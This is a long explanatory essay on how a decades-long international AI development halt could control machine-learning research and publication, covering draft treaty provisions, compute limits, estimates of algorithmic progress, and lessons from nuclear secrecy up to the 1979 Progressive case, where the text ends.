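# Controlling machine learning expertise and publication during a decades-long AI halt

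## Why would an AI halt have to control knowledge as well as chips?

An AI halt is an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable general-purpose AI. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing systems and working on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The proposals rely heavily on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and traceable. But building more capable systems also takes knowledge, some of it in papers and code and some in the heads of a fairly small number of people, so a halt lasting decades would have to control that too.

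### Who proposes a halt, and why it might last decades

The most detailed plans for a halt come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a halt as a global moratorium that continues until the field has justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, and aims for it to last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries". In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they broadly define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely.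 They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

The nearest equivalent in US politics is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office, the bill includes prison terms of up to 20 years, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and work towards a worldwide ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Milder measures have broader support. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that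 in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Their statement does not ask any company to slow down now, and a policy analyst who had talked to many of the signatories told Fortune that they did not want a pause.

The main reason for planning in decades is alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues consider the problem hard and the field immature, but they argue for a long halt mostly because they are uncertain how much time is needed. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short, so they want an agreement that can last and that governments can end early, rather than a halt that must run for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include a years-long record of solving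 alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project.

Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, that more capable ones would be more dangerous to create, and that nobody could be confident of controlling either kind. They accept that the plan might work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

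Others want the time to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the institute's leading figures, think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. One possible method of enhancement is uploading, which means running an emulation of a human brain on a computer. A comment on the update relays Yudkowsky's view that 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough without such enhancement. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain "likely a few decades away", so a halt that waited for it would be long even if the research went well.

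### Computing, algorithms and data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes frontier progress to computing power, algorithmic advances and data. More computing power allows developers to train larger models on larger datasets. Better algorithms improve performance with the same computing power and sometimes make new abilities possible. Training data includes text from the internet and artificially generated examples, and its quality matters as well as its amount. The computing used in training is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and has grown about fivefold a year for the largest models.

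Computing is the easiest of these inputs to police. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC fabricates them, and only ASML makes the necessary machines. The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is low by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

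The limit applies to the number of computing operations, but the danger comes from capability. Each year, algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less computing. Estimates of this progress usually include the effect of better data, because researchers seldom have the records to separate the two.

### A worked example

Suppose a given capability takes C₀ operations to reach when the halt begins, and the number needed falls by a factor of k each year. After t years, it takes C₀ / k^t operations. Scher and colleagues use k = 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the number needed falls by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, in ten years.

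If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, one that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would take about 1.7 × 10^19 ten years later. It would fall below 10^22 FLOP, where monitors would no longer detect it, after a little more than four years. The largest unmonitored cluster, running at its full theoretical speed, would initially need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. After ten years, it could reach the same capability in 18 minutes, and an ordinary home computer could do so in half a day to two days. By then, a developer who stayed within the original limit could legally train a system that would have taken 5.9 × 10^28 FLOP at the start.

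The authorities could compensate by lowering the limit each year, but each reduction would bring smaller and more numerous machines under inspection. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects control through computing to be infeasible by the time a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore also covers restricted research, divided into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and prohibited research. Barnett likewise concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

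Restrictions would have to slow progress a great deal. Let f be the fraction of the old yearly rate that survives in the exponent, so that the requirement after t years is C₀ / k^(ft). With k = 3 and f at one tenth, twenty years bring a fall of 3^2, or ninefold, which the authorities could offset by lowering the limit to about 10^23. With f at one half, twenty years bring the full 59,000-fold fall again. Higher starting rates make the difference larger still:

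| Yearly fall before the halt | Fall in 20 years, exponent cut to a tenth | Fall in 20 years, exponent cut to a half |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 59,000-fold |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 10 billion-fold |
| 20-fold | 400-fold | 10 trillion-fold |

These figures extrapolate a short historical trend. If the compute needed for training kept falling at the unrestricted rate of tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would need only ten thousand after twenty years, too few to train a capable general-purpose system. The decline must level off somewhere above that, but no one knows where.

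### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure describes language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Estimates that include newer models tend to be higher. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each capability level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with the least computing so far. The median line gave 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher expected 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

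Some recent figures are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) cites 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That estimate comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a science test with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. It therefore concerns the cost of using models more than the cost of training them.

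The evidence seems to support a rate of several times a year, and anything more exact is a guess. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" because developers often do not disclose how much computing they used, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and some estimates rest on a handful of models. The highest estimates may also be misleading when applied to a halt, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody already has. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, and a halt is mainly concerned with capabilities that no system has yet.

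These rates might not continue under a halt at all. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more as training runs grow. In Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, of the 6,930-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain for 2012 to 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale.

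If some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, a cap on computing would itself slow algorithmic progress, which would strengthen the case for controlling chips alone. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also left out improvements in the later stages of training and did not test better data, which Epoch AI considers a large part of recent progress. Epoch AI notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training computing, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

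### What a ban would do to research effort

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the total effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. People and companies mostly obey the law, prison sentences and stigma would deter many of the rest, and investors would withdraw. The estimate is not based on data, and Scher calls it speculative and says it depends on whether enforcement is credible.

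Even if the guess is good, a tenth of the effort might not produce a tenth of the progress. In a common model of AI research, which Epoch AI describes, each doubling of the total research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. If r = 1, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency implies that total research was tripling every year before the halt. If effort then stayed at a tenth of its last level for twenty years, efficiency would rise about 3.2-fold, less than the ninefold of the simple extrapolation. At half the old effort, it would rise twelvefold, compared with 59,000-fold in the simple extrapolation. In this model, progress was fast because effort was growing fast, so even holding effort constant would slow progress greatly.

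The model assumes that progress is smooth, but it has sometimes come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. One discovery of that size would use up most of a ninefold allowance meant to last twenty years. They also worry about approaches outside deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks, which might need far less computing. AI systems able to do research could also replace some of the missing human effort.

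Chip controls would not reliably stop people who continued AI research during a halt. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s is half the capacity that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. Proving that an idea works at full scale takes much more computing and is easier to detect, so chip controls would hamper the later stages of research more than the earlier ones.

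### Where the knowledge sits

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and a stranger can use. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people and teams acquire by practice and find hard to write down. A halt would need different controls for each. A rule on publication can keep new explicit knowledge from spreading, but it cannot recall what thousands of people have already downloaded. Tacit knowledge moves with the people who have it, and may weaken if they stop practising.

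Machine learning involves a lot of both explicit and tacit knowledge. Papers contain the explicit knowledge in the form that spreads most easily. For example, Gundlach and colleagues credit much progress to a better balance of model size and data, which is a ratio that anyone who has read it can apply. Code contains details that papers leave out. Individual researchers have judgement, especially about which ideas deserve an expensive test, since many that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. Teams know more than any one member does, because building a frontier model requires expertise in data preparation, network design, training algorithms and dividing a computation among thousands of chips.

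Trained models are another store of knowledge. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are a file that anyone can copy. Nobody can read a method out of them, but people can use them to make other models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it was trained from and needed about 3% of the computing, according to Epoch AI. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett adds that normal training leaves many copies on different machines, and that no developer can yet prove to another country that it has deleted them all.

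## What exactly would a ban on AI research forbid?

The most detailed proposal is Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It restricts only research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It has four classes of restricted research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing needed
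- ways to spread training over many sites so that it can happen outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the computing limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The two classes on chips protect the monitoring system, which relies on having few chip factories to watch. More efficient chips would also use less electricity, which would make a data centre easier to hide.

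Work on particular applications would stay legal as long as it did not advance general cognitive abilities. The draft encourages such work, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

### Who would draw the line

A Research Controls division within the draft treaty's technical body would sort restricted research into two categories, controlled and prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, let the division review it, and prevent prohibited research. The draft does not assign any topic to either category, so nobody could tell from the treaty alone whether a given project needed monitoring or was prohibited.

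The draft would also bar countries from helping with prohibited research elsewhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues wrote the clause broadly so that nobody could escape the ban by splitting a project between countries. Their example is a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. The clause concerns new research, so it would probably not affect a course on methods already in textbooks, but the draft is unclear on this.

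The division could also propose new boundaries. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change them immediately for thirty days. After that, the change would need the approval of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. This would allow a quick response to a surprising discovery, but it could also make lawful work illegal overnight.

The commentary on Article VIII is broader than the article. It calls for a prohibition on all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train, without the words "significantly" and "dramatically". Another version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is broader still:

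| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | MIRI's annotated version |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Significant gains in capability or dramatic savings in computing | Any gain in capability or in the efficiency of developing or using AI |
| Ordinary hardware | Methods designed to evade the computing limits | Any training method optimised for consumer hardware |
| AI other than machine learning | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence | All research |
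| Exemption for applications | Yes | None in Article VIII |
| Approval of new boundaries | The United States and China, each with a veto | A majority of a 15-member council |

Neither version is final. Scher's 2026 paper on verifying a research ban leaves out the question of which research to restrict.

### Cases near the line

Suppose a hospital laboratory finds a way to halve the cost of fine-tuning medical models (training existing models further on specialised data). The work looks exempt because its purpose is medical, but the method might also halve the cost for a general chatbot, since few fine-tuning methods depend on the subject. The method's status under Article VIII would depend on whether halving the cost is "dramatic", but it would be restricted under the commentary.

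The treaty's computing limits would not help much here. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment), so fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP, so the laboratory could use its new method without any inspector knowing, and only the research rule would restrict the method's spread to others.

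Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues cite the opacity of today's models as one reason alignment is difficult, and MIRI's annotated version invites countries to fund interpretability research, but neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. If an interpretability team found that much of a network contributed nothing during training, it would also have learned how to train models with less computing power. The team could not have known this beforehand, and Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The draft treaty would require governments to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, so the division could perhaps restrict such a result without banning interpretability research altogether.

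Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread well beyond its original use. The method trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, developed it for modern neural networks in 2017 as a way to teach systems goals that are hard to write down. They tested it on video games and simulated robots. By 2022, OpenAI was using it to make language models follow instructions, and then to make ChatGPT. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion parameters.

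A regulator in 2017 would have had good reason to approve the work as safety research. A regulator who foresaw its commercial effect might have prohibited it, and developers would then lack a tool they now also use to make models refuse harmful requests. Under a halt, the authorities could let developers keep using the existing method, but a successor would raise the same problem.

Better training data is another difficult case, because it can raise capabilities without any new algorithm. Scher expects an agreement would struggle to define and classify improvements in data. Rules could limit AI-generated text, the models that may produce it, or the subjects it covers.

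Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, could divide supporters of a halt. Scher and colleagues include it among the fields they might restrict if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, along with brain-inspired AI and older, rule-based approaches. But the brain emulation that some supporters hope for would need detailed knowledge of how neurons connect, so a ban on connectomics could close off one way of ending the halt. Article VIII would probably not restrict most current work, because a map of a brain is not a training method. The risk is that somebody could use such a map to work out how brains learn from so little data, and then build an AI system on the same principle. Classing the field as controlled might be a workable compromise, though monitors would still have to recognise the dangerous result.

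### Purposes, lists and effects

Article VIII defines forbidden research mainly by its effects. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a definition by purpose with lists of chemicals. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, or law enforcement.

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the general purpose criterion. It covers even chemicals that nobody has listed or invented yet. Because anyone can claim a peaceful purpose, the types and quantities of chemicals must also fit that purpose. NACWC, India's authority for the convention, explains in *Fundamental Provisions* that this more objective test protects against abuse of the test of intent.

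The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection, but they can miss important weapons. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes the Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations, partly because listing them would have publicised a new class of weapon. In 2018, attackers used one against a former Russian agent in Salisbury, England. The general purpose criterion already made using it as a weapon illegal, but countries did not agree to add Novichoks to the schedules until November 2019. Even then, the amendment left out a family of Novichoks that a Soviet chemist had described in a book ten years earlier.

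A list of forbidden AI methods would have the same weaknesses. It would miss later discoveries, and violators could learn what to try from a precise entry for a promising method. But a purpose test would work worse for AI than for chemicals. Most people who build more capable AI mean no harm, and Scher and colleagues want to prevent people from creating superintelligence by accident. An idea also has no quantity that could raise suspicion. A tonne of nerve agent is plainly too much for medical research, but a cheaper training method works for any purpose once it is known.

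The draft partly solves the problem by listing permitted methods instead of forbidden ones. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only the listed methods, so any new method, even one that nobody anticipated, would be forbidden until the technical body accepted it. However, this rule would not cover smaller experiments, where much of the research happens.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals that define forbidden AI by its effects, as whatever could cause human extinction, because a law has to apply before the harm occurs. It recommends clear limits on dangerous precursors, with liability that does not depend on intent. The draft treaty does this for training by treating any unauthorised development above its limits as aimed at superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also note that numerical limits in arms control prevent disputes over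 wording, as with the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974.

Article VIII has no such numbers. Scher's 2026 paper suggests a possible limit for the related problem of keeping new models from being able to do AI research. Under this limit, no more than 5% of a model's training data could be computer code, and the model would have to score below a set level on tests of research ability. Inspectors can apply a rule like this to a model and its data, but it is hard to see what numerical limit could apply to an idea.

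### Would a limit on computing be enough?

Some treaty proposals avoid the problem by not restricting research. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulating those above 10^21. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright, but has no clause on research. Countries would instead meet at least once a year to review the limits and lower them as algorithms improved.

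LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes a much narrower ban than one on AI research in general. The United States and China would both ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and the United States would give China equal access to computer chips.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons why they think a halt needs it. One is that steady algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. At the threefold yearly rate they use, Miotti's upper limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP in a little over six years to keep capabilities constant. A single H100 chip running at its full theoretical speed can perform 10^21 operations in twelve days.

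Their other reasons are that progress could jump suddenly and that approaches other than deep learning could succeed. They especially worry about methods that make much better use of fine-tuning or of the computing power models use to answer, because these could arrive with little warning. As evidence that large gains remain possible, they point out that people learn from far less data than current AI does. An annual review might come too late for either kind of surprise.

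Article VIII of the draft, as written, might allow steady progress through small improvements, because none of them is dramatic. Twelve improvements of 10% each, one a month, multiply to slightly more than threefold in a year. To stop this kind of progress, the division would have to follow the commentary and restrict small improvements too, and that restriction would cover much ordinary machine learning research.

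The case for limiting only computing is mainly practical. Inspectors can count chips, but verifying a research ban is one of the weak points of the plan, according to Scher (2025) in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* A limit on computing might also slow algorithmic progress without a research ban, if the largest gains depend on large training runs. A treaty like Miotti's could therefore work for several years. It seems much less likely to work for decades, unless algorithmic progress slows greatly on its own.

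### Would a vague ban stop lawful research?

Uncertainty about where the line falls could discourage far more research than the treaty forbids. A scientist who could go to prison for crossing it would sensibly stay well away, and universities and funders would probably be even more cautious. The hospital laboratory in the earlier example might never look for a cheaper method. Scher accepts that governments could misuse verification to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly.

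Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it. Their draft would let researchers ask the division whether a project is allowed. Scher's 2026 paper adds the option of registering research plans in advance, mainly to prevent accidental violations. US ethics boards already review studies on human subjects before they begin, and Scher thinks automation could make reviews of AI research much faster than theirs. An approved plan would give a researcher some protection and make it harder for a violator to claim ignorance. But reviewers would find it as hard as anyone else to predict what a project will lead to, and a cautious reviewer would probably refuse doubtful cases.

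Scher responds to claims that nobody could ever ban AI research by calling the idea "only a little crazy". Governments already restrict work on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and Scher thinks AI researchers find the idea strange because their field has had so little regulation. It remains unclear how far the US constitution would allow such a ban. The weapons restrictions show that governments can forbid some research, but they are weaker evidence that a ban on AI research could stay narrow. Few civilian chemists need to make nerve agents, whereas Scher concedes that the same improvements make AI both more useful and more dangerous.

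A ban would strongly discourage alignment and interpretability researchers, who study the same general-purpose models and whose work a long halt is supposed to make time for. An exemption for safety research would protect them, but in 2017 it would also have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was later used to build commercial chatbots. Treating safety research as controlled, with a review of results before publication, would let the work continue and give the authorities a chance to stop such a result from spreading, though they would have to recognise its importance before anyone had used it in a product.

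## Did nuclear secrecy keep the knowledge from spreading?

In 1940, physicists tried reviewing nuclear fission research before publication to keep it from helping Nazi Germany. The US government later built a much stricter system, which is still in force. Secrecy probably delayed some bomb programmes, but a shortage of bomb material seems to have delayed them more.

### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions, in which neutrons from one nucleus set off reactions in others, in 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as governments still do with some inventions. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists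 found secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind.

In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split. A chain reaction would be possible if each fission released enough neutrons to cause another, but nobody had measured the number. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He promised to cable if American physicists agreed on any restrictions. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

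The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, but Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the *Physical Review* hold their papers. On 31 March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* all supported the plan. Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

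Joliot-Curie refused, for several reasons that Weart describes. He believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power would come much sooner than a bomb. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, the French would lose credit and perhaps money for further research. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and an inaccurate American press release made it seem that the main facts were already out. Joliot-Curie later wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the subject.

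On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and Soviet physicists may have done the same. Szilard had persuaded almost everyone he needed to delay publishing, but the French refused, and once they had published, the others had little to gain by waiting.

### The journals hold papers back

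After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. A US government committee on uranium left it to the physicists to decide whether to publish. Szilard suggested paying young researchers extra if they held back papers, because they were giving up a chance to build their reputations.

Two results from the spring of 1940 were especially sensitive. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which two Berkeley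 physicists reported the first step of the process Turner had described, without having seen its connection to fission.

The letter brought protests from as far away as Britain and helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, to organise a voluntary system of pre-publication review. Journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised authors that their papers would eventually be published, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, without government involvement. Some months later, Glenn Seaborg's group submitted letters reporting the discovery of plutonium, but these did not appear in full until after the war, according to Bernstein in *Secrets*.

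Weart thinks withholding the carbon figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American figure might have corrected them. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, discusses the later wartime secrecy in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013). He points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that the Germans knew nothing of the American one.

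### What the silence gave away

In 1942, Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving in the Red Army when he looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes a similar reaction from the physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues, who noticed the drop in fission papers and pressed Soviet officials harder to take the subject seriously.

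The Soviets had other clues besides the missing papers. A 1940 article in the *New York Times* had already alerted Soviet researchers to American and German work, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), and in September 1941 a spy in London confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Stalin began a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after prompting from his scientists and spies. Flerov's letter probably strengthened an existing case based on intelligence reports.

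An AI halt would be public, so people would already know that papers were being restricted. Missing papers could still reveal which methods were promising. If reviewers blocked papers on one training method and passed everything else, specialists would probably notice. Reviewers could hide the gap by holding back papers from the whole field, but that would do much more damage to lawful research.

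### Compartments and the Smyth Report

The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, employed about 500,000 people. Groves imposed compartmentalisation, so people learned only what they needed for their own work. Security staff also read mail and listened to telephone calls. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein 2015) notes that they caught no spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

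On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published its own account of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two motives. The science administrators who proposed it thought citizens needed some basic facts to decide what to do about atomic energy. Groves wanted a clear limit on what people who had worked on the project could say. They could talk about anything in the report, but had to keep everything else secret. He feared that without this limit, the secrets would escape through many small leaks. He and the science administrator James Conant also had Smyth name more of the people involved, because Groves worried that scientists who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

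The rules allowed Smyth to include only what was already known, fairly obvious, or of no real use in producing bombs. Basic nuclear physics met these rules. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, found that Smyth had to cut implosion (the use of explosives to compress the bomb's core), the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Groves argued that an average scientist could hardly do the metallurgy and chemistry without materials available only inside the project. His reasoning seems sound, because secrecy is most useful where outsiders cannot easily rediscover the result. In AI, the equivalent would be a finding that appears only in very large training runs, which nobody could legally repeat during a halt.

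The British disliked the plan to publish the Smyth Report, and critics thought the report would help the Soviet Union too much. The first version included a sentence on how by-products of fission can interfere with a reactor, but somebody removed it from the Princeton University Press edition. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition but included the sentence word for word, according to a post reproduced by voiks in *Солженицын и «Отчет Смита»*. They had presumably compared the two versions, so the deletion may also have helped them by showing what the Americans considered sensitive.

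### What the spies delivered

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British delegation and passed information to the Soviet Union. Compartmentalisation did little to limit what he knew. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, included him in discussions of every aspect of the project, so he knew more than most of the other scientists, according to *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books. He gave the Soviets the critical mass of a uranium bomb, his own theoretical work on separating uranium isotopes, and key information on implosion. At least two other people at Los Alamos also spied for the Soviet Union.

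The Soviets used Fuchs's data as a goal and as a check on their own results rather than simply copying the American design, Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021). They did not entirely trust the intelligence, and they repeated the work independently. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the scientists responded by publishing the secret record. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, the scientists accepted that intelligence had spared them false trails but said it had left them many questions to solve. Fuchs could pass on explicit knowledge, but Soviet teams had to acquire the tacit knowledge by doing the work.

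Fuchs confessed in writing in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the case affected that order, but concludes that it influenced the next one.

### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear work from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created the legal category of Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists until officials decide to release it. On its face, the law applies even to an idea a private citizen has at home.

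A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 kept the category of Restricted Data and explicitly added weapon design to its definition, but opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose role now belongs to the Department of Energy, could release data if publication would not create an undue risk to national defence. To release data mainly about the military use of atomic weapons, it also needed the Defense Department's agreement, and the president would settle any dispute.

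Small groups of experts write guides on what to keep secret, and reviewers apply them to documents. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that about seven people wrote the guidelines that the whole system depends on. Reviewers can apply the guides inconsistently. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same guide in which different reviewers had blacked out different parts, and by combining them he could sometimes read the full text.

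The penalties depend on intent. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who discloses Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Until 1969 the law also allowed the death penalty. Someone who only has reason to believe the disclosure will do either faces up to ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Communication of Restricted Data*. Officials and contractors who knowingly disclose the data to an unauthorised person, but without that intent, face a fine of up to $12,500 under the U.S. Code. Prosecutions have been rare.

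### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the government tried to apply this law to a magazine, *The Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for it explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had worked out the design from encyclopaedia articles, other public material, interviews with scientists and tours of weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate on nuclear weapons. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article for accuracy. The department asked the magazine not to publish it, and the government then sued.

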